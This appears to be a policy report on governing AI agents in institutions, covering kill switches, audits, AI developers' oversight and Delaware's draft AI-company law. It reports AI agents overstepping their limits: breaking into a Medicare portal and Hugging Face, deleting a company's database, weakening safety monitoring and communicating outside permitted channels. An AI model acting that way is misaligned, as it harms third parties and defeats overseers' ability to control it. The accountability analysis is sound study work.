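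The insurer should keep its records where the agent cannot reach them. Crane lost the backups because Railway stored them with the data they were meant to protect. The insurer should send its logs to a separate system that allows new entries but no changes or deletions, and should keep its own copy of anything its suppliers record. Because these records can also prove that the insurer knew about a fault, it should act quickly on any fault they show.

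### Who can stop the software?

Knight's staff could see that something was badly wrong, but no one had told them when to disconnect the router. The insurer should decide in advance when to suspend an agent. It could let any of its ten employees suspend an agent, while only the head of claims could restart it. People hesitate to stop a system if they expect blame for a false alarm, so the rule should protect anyone who stops it in good faith.

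Suspending one type of decision is often enough. If the insurer suspends automatic refusals under the flood exclusion, about 150 refusals a day go to people, slightly more than one reviewer handles in a day, and the agents can continue with everything else. But the software must let staff switch off one type of decision without the others. The EU's requirement that a firm know which algorithm sent each order serves the same purpose.

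Some stops have to be automatic because a person can't always act in time. A person might suspend flood refusals within an hour, which would be quick enough for the insurer. A response that slow would not have helped PocketOS, or Knight, which lost an average of about $10 million for each minute of trading.

An attempt to stop the AI can fail if it depends on the part that has broken. The supplier of the claims software might be offline, or an agent might hold a second credential that nobody remembered to cancel. The insurer's bank could provide a backup by blocking payments when the insurer asks, much as exchanges provide a backup for traders. The insurer can test whether these methods would work in an emergency only by running a drill.

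### Meeting obligations after a stop

Stopping an AI claims agent prevents it from making more mistakes, but the insurer's 30-day deadlines still apply. Ten people each reviewing 140 claims a day would need 143 working days to decide the claims that arrive in a single day. They could decide only about 15% of those claims before the deadline.

If the insurer's agents normally decide claims on the day they arrive and can handle 400,000 a day when necessary, they could be offline for three days and catch up in another three. The insurer therefore has good reason to stop them early instead of repairing them while they keep refusing people.

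During a longer stop, the insurer needs another way to pay claims. It could return to the previous version of its software, if it has kept a working copy and that version doesn't have the same fault. It could also pay small claims provisionally. Suppose half of a day's claims, or 100,000, are for less than $500, with an average of $200, and the agents would normally refuse a tenth of them. Paying them all without examination would cost an extra $2 million. That is expensive, and dishonest claimants would take advantage if they knew about it, but customers with valid claims would be paid on time.

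The EU requires trading firms to have plans for the loss of systems, staff and suppliers that include other ways to manage open orders and positions. Firms must test these plans every year. An insurer could easily write "staff will process claims manually" in its plan without calculating whether it has enough staff to do so.

### Auditors and outsiders

Someone who doesn't run the agents should check that these arrangements work. Knight carried out reviews, but the first mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they functioned. Nobody considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A better audit starts from the obligation and looks for ways the institution could breach it.

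For the insurer, an auditor could send test claims with known answers through a copy of the live system. If the agents wrongly refuse one valid flood claim in 20, testing 60 valid flood claims would give a 95% chance of finding the fault. This method doesn't rely on tired reviewers to recognise a mistake, but the auditor has to think of testing flood claims.

An auditor isn't very independent if the insurer can dismiss it for reporting bad news. Knight's settlement required it to hire an outside consultant whom it could not dismiss without approval from the SEC's staff. The consultant also could not take other work from Knight for two years afterwards. An institution could adopt similar terms voluntarily, perhaps by letting only its board's audit committee end the contract.

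Customers will find some faults that every internal check misses, so they need to be able to reach a person. Conventus Law's *Singapore introduces new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* notes that the framework recommends a human contact for people who deal with agents. That contact also needs the power to correct the error. At Andon Market, for example, a human employee was at the counter but couldn't take payment for two mugs.

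The route shouldn't depend on how much attention a customer can attract. Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the deletion, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that his post received more than 6.8 million views. It isn't clear whether the publicity sped up the recovery, but most of the insurer's customers couldn't attract that much attention. The insurer can put a telephone number on every refusal letter, let the person who answers order a payment, and measure how long corrections take. After each correction, it should also search for other customers with the same problem.

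### Singapore's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and bank guidance

Singapore's framework for agentic AI is the closest published match to these arrangements. It covers limits on agents, their identities, approval points, testing, monitoring, gradual rollout and the division of responsibility with suppliers. The government launched it at Davos in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

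The IMDA framework's main gap is that it starts from the agent and its risks. It recommends a central catalogue that ties each agent to a supervising agent, a person or a department. That would help the insurer find a forgotten agent, but not a forgotten promise. If an agent is tied only to another agent, the catalogue also doesn't show which person answers for it, unless it follows the chain to a person. The framework is voluntary guidance, and its case studies come from organisations that use or sell the systems they describe.

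ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI in general. Under the standard, the organisation sets a policy, assigns roles, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself, and has its managers review and improve how it manages AI. An annex lists controls such as keeping event logs and letting outsiders report harm. The organisation can leave out a control if it justifies doing so. Outside auditors can then certify the organisation, which Singapore's framework doesn't provide for.

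A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 is evidence that the insurer has a working method for managing AI, but not that the agents pay valid claims. Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had processes, and the SEC held that this did not amount to certifying that its controls complied. A customer or supplier should read an ISO certificate with the same caution.

In 2011, American bank regulators issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a model that is wrong or misused. They asked banks to have models independently validated, keep monitoring them, and compare their results with what happened. In April 2026 they replaced this guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

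The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to AI agents, and that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them. The guidance is weak even for the models it covers. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes one of the regulators as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism".

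Leaving agents out may be sensible if the 2011 approach doesn't suit them. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026) argue in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* that this approach assumes a model stays the same between reviews, whereas some agents are continually retrained. Many agents run on models that don't change during use, so the argument applies to them mainly when a supplier updates the model. The insurer would still benefit from independent validation and from comparing decisions with outcomes, and it could repeat both after every update.

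Few financial firms seem to have replaced the old method. Aldridge and Krawciw report that 88% of the finance professionals they polled had no working governance framework for AI agents. The LinkedIn poll was voluntary, so the true figure could be quite different. Their count of official filings is more reliable. Of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI, only 24 reported a formal policy for governing it.

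### How well tested are these arrangements?

No controlled trial in an automated institution supports any of the nine arrangements. Evidence from accidents or from years of use in automated trading supports some of them, while others rest on little more than common sense.

| Arrangement | Best evidence | Standing for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic limits | Knight's limits could not stop its orders; PocketOS's token was too powerful | Supported by accidents |
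| Approval or delay | A double-check could have caught Knight's error; Railway's website already allowed deletions to be undone | Delay better supported than approval |
| Power to stop | Knight kept trading while engineers looked for the fault; the EU requires a stop function | Supported in trading, rarely tested elsewhere |
| Records | The SEC could reconstruct Knight's error in detail | Good for explaining failures, less clear for preventing them |
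| Separate duties | Long use in accounting; Seymour Cash was a poor check on Claudius | Supported for access, weak for judgement |
| Continuity plan | The EU requires yearly tests of trading firms' plans | Mostly recommended |
| Independent audit | Knight's own reviews missed the gaps in its controls | Mostly recommended |
| Route to a person | Robodebt and Andon Market show the harm when it is missing | Supported by failures, not by trials |
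| Obligation register | Knight's incomplete list of controls hindered its reviews | Only recommended |

Accidents are biased evidence because investigators study the firms where a control was missing, and hardly anyone writes about the times a limit stopped a bad order. Investigators also know the outcome, which makes a missing double-check look more obvious than it did beforehand. The case for automatic limits is still strong, because it is easy to trace how they would have cut Knight Capital's losses.

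These risk controls are also fairly cheap. PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Brokers' Risk Paperwork Rolling Indefinitely* gives the SEC's estimate that about 500 brokers each spend 160 hours a year complying with Rule 15c3-5. Including hardware and software, that comes to about $92,000 per broker, roughly what Knight Capital lost every half second during its 2012 trading failure.

The insurer could test several of the less proven arrangements in an afternoon. An auditor would pick one refused claim and time how long staff take to explain the refusal from the records alone. The head of claims would try to suspend flood refusals without the supplier's help. An outsider would call the number on the refusal letter and ask for a correction. If the insurer repeated these tests every quarter and published the times, other institutions would have better evidence than any framework now provides.

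## How do AI companies govern the work their own systems do?

AI developers are an early test of these arrangements because they have handed more of their own work to AI than most institutions have. AI writes most of the code at the leading developers and does a growing share of their research. These companies have boards, committees and officers who can stop a model, and in late 2026 two of them began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. But the people who could have stopped OpenAI's agents that year learned too late what the agents were doing, and hardly anyone outside the company could penalise it.

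### How much of the work does AI do?

The latest company figures measure the speed of AI progress. In a securities filing of November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold, which comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. The threshold requires that Anthropic's models are improving, or that Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It also requires that AI's own research work, as opposed to more computing power, is a plausible cause.

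METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent months examining the same question with access to Anthropic's private data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated that AI probably caused most of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

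A company whose engineers approved every change could still double its speed, so a doubling of speed doesn't show how much work goes on without people. The number of unattended runs is more informative. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI searched "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" for past misbehaviour by its agents. If one run in a million involved serious misconduct, every billion runs would contain 1,000 cases. No staff could read billions of records, so software has to do most of the searching.

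OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the economist Tyler Cowen in a 2025 interview that it would be a failure on his part if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive. Under Delaware law, which governs OpenAI, a program probably couldn't legally hold that office. Replacing the human chief executive with an AI would also deprive the board of the officer with the widest duty to bring it bad news.

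### What OpenAI's agents did

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to a count that Fortune reported that month. In the best-known incidents, agents broke into other organisations' systems or used other people's websites without permission. OpenAI has also disclosed that agents weakened the company's safety monitoring.

The number of published cases is a poor way to compare companies, because a developer that published nothing would appear to have the best record. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* drew 21 cases from documents that Anthropic publishes about its models and only three from an OpenAI post. That difference may only mean that Anthropic described more of its incidents in enough detail to list.

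OpenAI's handling of an incident on DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, shows how much disclosure depends on the company's choice. OpenAI's agents had been active on the forum since mid-May and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Outside researchers made this public, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already. That might be a fair reason to leave a case out of a research paper, but it is a bad reason for not telling the people whose forum it was.

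OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such incidents during training, testing and use. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety researchers doubted whether a voluntary framework would be enough.

### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information, or deleted anything. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the agent reached four Australian government systems in all.

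Nobody told the Australian government for 83 days. Documents that a minister later tabled in parliament, which Information Age set out in order, allow a fairly exact division of the delay:

| Period | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI had recorded it but had not told the government |
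| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unread in an inbox for security tips from the public |
| 10 to 19 September | Nine days from the email | The news travelled from the agency to the prime minister's office |

During the first period, OpenAI did not know about the breach, and it found it only because it was reviewing old runs after a more serious incident in July. It then chose to wait before telling the agencies. OpenAI says it wanted to give them a detailed account when its investigation was complete, and admits that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Better monitoring would shorten the first delay, but a simple rule could remove most of the second. For example, a company could be required to tell the owner of an affected system within three days, even if the facts are incomplete.

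OpenAI responded to the breach by publishing an account of it and offering to brief the agency's security staff. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the notice took "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). The government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and said it would investigate whether the breach broke the law. It also plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

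The government accounted for its conduct more formally than OpenAI, which mostly decided for itself what to explain and when. On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages because a senator had asked for them. They showed delays by both the government and OpenAI. In Bovens's terms, the minister faced a forum that could demand documents and pass judgement.

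### Who can stop a model?

The developers' published safety policies assign the decisions to different people. Some of OpenAI's rules come from agreements it made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured in October 2025.

| Developer | Oversight at board level | Decisions below the board |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its board; a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares, can choose most of the directors | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
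| OpenAI | The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company | The company's leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | The board of its parent company, Alphabet | DeepMind's executives, with reviews by internal safety councils |

The directors also owe the ordinary duties of any board. Below board level, Anthropic's arrangement is the clearest because it gives a named officer a share in the decision. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relies on councils, which makes it harder to tell who would answer for a bad decision. But it extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

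OpenAI's committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release. The power to halt a release is less useful against a model that the company never meant to release, such as the one behind the July incident.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what went wrong inside the company before its agents broke into Hugging Face. In late May, a team saw an agent communicating and using the internet in ways OpenAI had not allowed. On 5 July, after the agents had disrupted an internal system, OpenAI opened a security incident. The leaders of the response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. Staff repaired the system and resumed the tests, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within days.

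Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation, who said that OpenAI noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and alerted the FBI.

OpenAI then isolated the model and delayed its most advanced training runs, even though delays hurt a company in a close race. So someone had the authority to stop the work. The leaders who restarted the tests in July probably had that authority too, but the warning from May had not reached them in a form they could use. Knight Capital's staff had the same problem with their unread emails.

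OpenAI might have solved this by requiring someone to search for earlier reports about the same agents before the tests resumed. That search would have had a good chance of finding the May observation. A register of obligations would not have solved the problem, because the difficulty was recognising what a strange observation meant.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Altman and Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers also signed a White House accord that month, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. METR had already examined agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models.

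Anthropic acted first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, but Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto publication.

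A company can hide a lot even without a veto. METR's first big report under such terms, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, and a safety evaluator should probably share it, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check its reasoning.

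There is some evidence that the trust is deserved. METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected METR's findings, and it did so at the top of the report. It also publicly disagreed with Anthropic about a risk report the company had published in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside evaluators are there to raise this sort of disagreement, because a company that judges its own thresholds has a reason to find that it hasn't reached them.

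OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations. Their tasks and limits differ greatly.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models try to subvert controls, including during internal use | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo proves it independently |
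| METR | Looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type | It works within that run and the access agreed for it |
| Transluce | Reviews OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour, in a six-week pilot from early December | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Studies the inner workings of models to help monitor and correct training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

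OpenAI may also ask for redactions of confidential information. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its own work as essential, and OpenAI agreed to it. According to the terms Apollo published, OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. The company also wants time to fix what assessors find before publication, a principle it set out in September (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could use, but much less sense for a finding that the company failed to tell somebody about a breach.

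Several researchers were disappointed. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

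This restriction matters because of how the July incident began. In May, one team had seen the useful information, but the responsible leaders had not understood it. An assessor might find such information by reading messages or chatting with an engineer at lunch. An assessor allowed to speak only to approved staff would probably find it later, or not at all.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme falls well short of what Altman promised. Mowshowitz also questions whether Goodfire is an outside check, since its work resembles a contractor's. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but its reports to OpenAI's researchers are still not public.

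Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is franker than most announcements of this kind. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and will publish which of its access requests OpenAI refused. However, its agreement excludes internal-only models from the published findings, and those are the models most relevant to an institution that automates its own work. The full findings go to OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee, where Transluce can also take disputes. The committee would therefore see what is withheld from the public, which is a real improvement on relying on management alone.

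Both companies still choose their evaluators and set the terms. No regulator protects these evaluators from dismissal the way the SEC protected Knight Capital's consultant, and either company could decline to renew an arrangement that produced embarrassing reports.

### What the law requires for internal models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, directly addresses how AI developers use their own models internally. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of that risk, every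 three months or on another reasonable schedule.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. The Medicare breach probably didn't count, because the law covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and most of its other categories also involve physical or catastrophic harm. Another category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If the breach had counted, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Australia, but the California office would have had no duty to tell a health agency in Canberra.

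New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, including on internal use, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas California's limit is $1 million per violation. These sums are small for such large companies, so the reports are likely to matter more than the fines.

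The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Under the code's safety chapter, developers should assign responsibility for the most serious risks at every level, from a board committee that oversees them to executives who own them and staff who check independently. They should also assess risk throughout a model's life, starting before release. Of the three, the code comes closest to a plan for who is responsible for what. Developers that breach the Act's duties on these models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

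The code is weaker on models that stay inside the company. The AI Act's duties begin when a developer puts a model on the EU market. According to the Act's introductory text, a model doesn't count as on the market if it is used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that an agent doing its research meets these conditions. That argument would be much harder to make if the agent broke into a European hospital's computers, but the duty to assess the risk would then come only after the break-in.

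### Do these arrangements make anyone answerable?

Authority is the strongest part of this governance, since each company has people who can stop a model, and OpenAI has done so. It is less clear that they would do it before any visible harm, because a chief executive who pauses work lets competitors catch up. Boards can overrule or replace a chief executive, but when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

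Information is weaker, since in both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases the records existed for weeks before anyone with responsibility understood them. The embedded evaluators should help, and their reports to OpenAI's committee may help more than the public versions. Given Anthropic's redactions, an obvious next step is to send the unredacted report to a public authority. A regulator that received METR's evidence could test METR's conclusions without helping a competitor.

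Consequences are the weakest part of this governance. OpenAI has had bad publicity, lost training time and faced investigations, but these consequences depended heavily on what the company disclosed and what outside researchers happened to find. An institution that suffers mainly when it discloses problems has a reason to disclose less. A fixed duty to notify the owners of affected systems, with a penalty for lateness, would at least make staying silent worse for the institution than sending an early, incomplete notice.

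Automation also weakens a check that none of these policies mentions: employees who can notice problems, report them and resist management. The revolt of 2023 worked because OpenAI could not operate without its staff. SB 53 relies partly on employees too, and protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. The first sign of trouble before the Hugging Face break-in came from a team that noticed an agent behaving oddly. Software that replaced such a team might detect more, but no whistleblower law would protect it, and the company could switch it off.

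## Would the Delaware and Argentine bills for AI-run companies keep someone answerable?

Delaware's draft bill and two bills in Argentina would let software run a whole company, but each would keep someone answerable for it. Delaware's bill relies mainly on money, requiring the company to hold capital and its owner to top it up. The Argentine bills rely more on a named person. Both methods leave gaps, because the owner of a Delaware company can be another company with limited liability, and the person named in Argentina may have little power over the software.

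### Can a company already exist without people?

Some lawyers think existing American law already allows it. In the mid-2010s the legal scholar Shawn Bayern described how to build an LLC with nobody in it:

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member, meaning its only owner.
2. The member adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC does whatever a particular program decides.
3. The member withdraws, and the LLC carries on without members.

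The third step is the doubtful one, because under a uniform act that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 days without a member. Bayern argued that an operating agreement can override this rule, since it isn't on the act's list of rules that agreements can't change. As a fallback, he proposed a pair of LLCs that own each other, so that each always has a member. Courts haven't tested either design, and a judge might refuse to read a statute written for business owners as allowing a company without any.

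John Nay, who founded the AI company Norm Ai, and the law professor Daniel Gervais discussed the idea in a 2023 essay in *Science*. They found no clear obstacle in several states' law to a company that AI runs "with no human at the helm", according to *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). This is weaker than finding that the law permits such a company. They wanted to give AI agents a legal form, instead of banning powerful AI, so that courts would have something to act against.

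Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Nay's co-author on the later article, is Delaware's Secretary of State. According to Government Technology, she told a state commission that an AI agent probably couldn't start an LLC in Delaware because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. She and Bayern could both be right, because in his design a human starts the company and then leaves.

A memberless LLC would be a poor defendant. It might have a bank account, but no owner would have to add money to it, and nobody would have the power to replace a faulty program. Werbach's *Agents, Inc* argues that existing law can't close the accountability gap that AI agents create. Courts need to identify who is responsible, trace what caused the harm, establish who had authority and, where money is at risk, find funds to cover the harm. Bayern's company would meet the first need only formally, because the responsible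 party would be a company with no owners.

### Who could take part in Delaware's trial

The Delaware General Assembly's draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), is dated 2 June 2026. One chapter would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. Another would set up a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which the state can exempt businesses from some of its rules. No legislator had introduced the draft by 19 November, according to *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026). The draft would need three-fifths of each house to pass because it imposes a tax.

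An AIC has exactly one member, which owns the company, and an AI agent that runs it as manager. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) is therefore only half right to describe the plan as giving an AI agent its own legal entity.

The draft rules out Bayern's design, because an AIC without a member dissolves. An AIC also can't be a member of another AIC, so two AICs can't own each other directly. But a Delaware LLC can be a member, and no clause stops an AIC from owning that LLC, so two AICs could perhaps own each other through two LLCs. The committee that approves applications would probably refuse this arrangement, but a permanent law should forbid it.

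The trial is narrower than most accounts suggest. Only an entity organised in Delaware can apply to the sandbox, although the AIC chapter allows the member to be a person or an entity, as Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez write. An AIC in the trial can test its service only with "counterparties", a term defined to exclude individuals. Quinn introduces the proposal with Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market, but that shop couldn't operate in the trial because it sells mugs to walk-in customers.

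The customer with the flooded kitchen couldn't buy a policy from an AIC either. This protects consumers during the trial, but legislators would learn little about how AI-run companies treat consumers.

But a small business could be a customer. Suppose the insurer is a Delaware corporation and forms an AIC to sell flood insurance to businesses. The draft bars AICs from banking but not from insurance, and the state's insurance regulator could veto any exemption from its rules. A company that owns a café buys a policy. The café's kitchen floods, and the AIC's agent wrongly refuses the claim.

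### Five tests of capital

The insurer must give the AIC enough cash at the start to make it "adequately capitalized". Section 81-102 defines this with five tests, and the AIC has to pass all of them:

1. It can continue as a going concern.
2. It has enough capital for its type of business.
3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its assets exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount.
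5. Its cash and similar assets at least equal that minimum.

The Secretary of State sets the minimum. The draft gives no figure and doesn't tie the minimum to the risks of a particular business. The second test has to account for those risks, but it is one of the vaguest.

Suppose the minimum is $1 million. The AIC has $12 million in assets, including $3 million in cash, and owes $10 million. It passes the fourth test with $1 million to spare, and it could pay the insurer almost that much in profit. Before it pays, the agent's misreading of the flood exclusion leaves it owing another $6 million to the café and other customers. It now owes $16 million and needs assets of more than $17 million, so it is just over $5 million short.

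Section 81-402 requires the member to add capital "as necessary to keep the AIC adequately capitalized", and section 81-403 lets a creditor enforce that duty. Read literally, these sections would let the café force the insurer to put in the missing $5 million, so limited liability would give the insurer very little protection.

But under section 81-303, membership alone doesn't make the member liable for the AIC's debts, "by way of contribution or otherwise". A court could reconcile the sections by requiring the insurer to fund the normal running of the business but not the cost of a disaster. Or it could treat the top-up as a separate duty that section 81-303 doesn't affect. The café's chance of being paid in full might depend on which reading the court chose, so the drafters should settle the point before anyone introduces the bill.

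Even on the narrower reading, the café would have some advantages over a creditor of an ordinary Delaware LLC, which needs no minimum capital. But the café might not have insurance to rely on, because section 81-704 allows an AIC to buy liability cover without requiring it.

### What the agent knew and what it recorded

Section 81-103 would also help the café. An AIC and its agent are presumed to know any fact the agent possesses or can derive from its "structure, abilities, and training". The agent is also presumed to have intended its acts and any consequences an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen.

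These presumptions address the problem that a company run by software may have no guilty mind. If the café sued for refusal in bad faith, the AIC couldn't defend itself just by saying that no person had read the file. The agent had the policy, so the law would presume the AIC knew the exclusion didn't apply. An AIC that signed the onion contract Claudius was ready to sign would have a similar problem, since the model could probably have recalled the 1958 ban.

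The presumption of knowledge may be too broad, because a model can derive many facts from its training that no sensible manager would think to look up. The draft also leaves open how an AIC could rebut either presumption.

Section 81-301 requires the agent to document any action it takes in a signed record, and an electronic mark counts as a signature. An agent that made 200,000 decisions a day would need 200,000 records, which software can easily produce. This record-keeping duty is stricter than that of most human managers.

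It doesn't determine whether the owner is protected. According to the newsletter The Innovation Attorney, the member keeps its liability shield only if the AIC has adequate capital, keeps a log and tells counterparties they are dealing with a test entity. But of these conditions, Section 81-303 mentions only adequate capital. It also provides that failing to observe formalities in managing the AIC isn't by itself a reason to make the member liable.

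An AIC that kept no records would break the law, and the state could suspend it, but the insurer might keep its liability shield. A sensible amendment would make the shield depend on the records. Without them, the café can't easily prove what the agent did, and a member that could lose its shield would have a reason to check that the AIC kept them.

The draft makes the manager an agent of the AIC, so ordinary agency law would decide most disputes, including those about an offer that exceeded the agent's limit. The same newsletter also suggests that a contract would bind an AIC only if the agent's compliance system could prove that the agent acted within its authority, but the draft has no such rule.

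State officials could inspect all these records on request, and the insurer would have to keep them for two years after the trial. The public could see much less, because records that participants submit to the sandbox's officials would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. The supervising committee would have to publish a final report, but interim reports would be optional. A court could still order the AIC to give the café evidence for a lawsuit.

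### When the owner would have to pay

The insurer's protection as the AIC's owner has several exceptions, and they are broader than the phrase "liability shield" suggests.

| Why the insurer might have to pay | What the café would have to show | Section |
|---|---|---|
| The AIC lacked capital | The AIC failed a capital test when the agent acted, and ordinary law would treat the AIC as the insurer's agent or instrument | 81-303(c) |
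| Fraud or a "willful" breach of the law | The insurer used the AIC to commit it | 81-303(d) |
| Business outside the AIC's stated purpose | The insurer caused or allowed it, and knew or should have known that it was outside the purpose | 81-303(d) |
| The insurer's own wrongdoing | The insurer broke a duty of its own, for example by setting up the agent carelessly | 81-302(c) |
| An unpaid contribution | The insurer failed to add capital that it owed | 81-403 |

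Under the draft's loose definition, a breach is "willful" if whoever committed it should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. It is less clear whose knowledge counts. If the agent committed the breach, it is presumed to know a great deal, so almost any illegal act might be willful. But the café would still have to show that the insurer "used" the AIC to commit the breach, and a court might require some deliberate choice by the insurer.

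The café would have difficulty proving a lack of capital because it would need to know the AIC's finances at the time of the refusal, and the AIC's own software might well keep the accounts. The draft lets state officials audit an AIC's records but doesn't require a regular independent audit.

Public debate has mostly overlooked the exception for an owner's own conduct, which keeps the most useful part of negligence law in place. If the insurer gave the agent a credential that could delete other companies' data, as happened at PocketOS, and the agent used it, the victims could sue the insurer for its own carelessness. The AIC's separate legal existence would be no defence.

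Another safeguard, the member's fiduciary duties of loyalty and care to the AIC, is weaker than it looks. Only the member can sue in the AIC's name, so the insurer, as the member, would have to sue itself. Creditors can demand missing capital, but the draft gives them no similar right to enforce these duties.

Even if the insurer had to pay, its own shareholders would have limited liability. A thinly funded company could be a weaker owner than the insurer. The draft requires applicants to prove that they are themselves adequately capitalised, but only when they apply.

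### How an AIC stops

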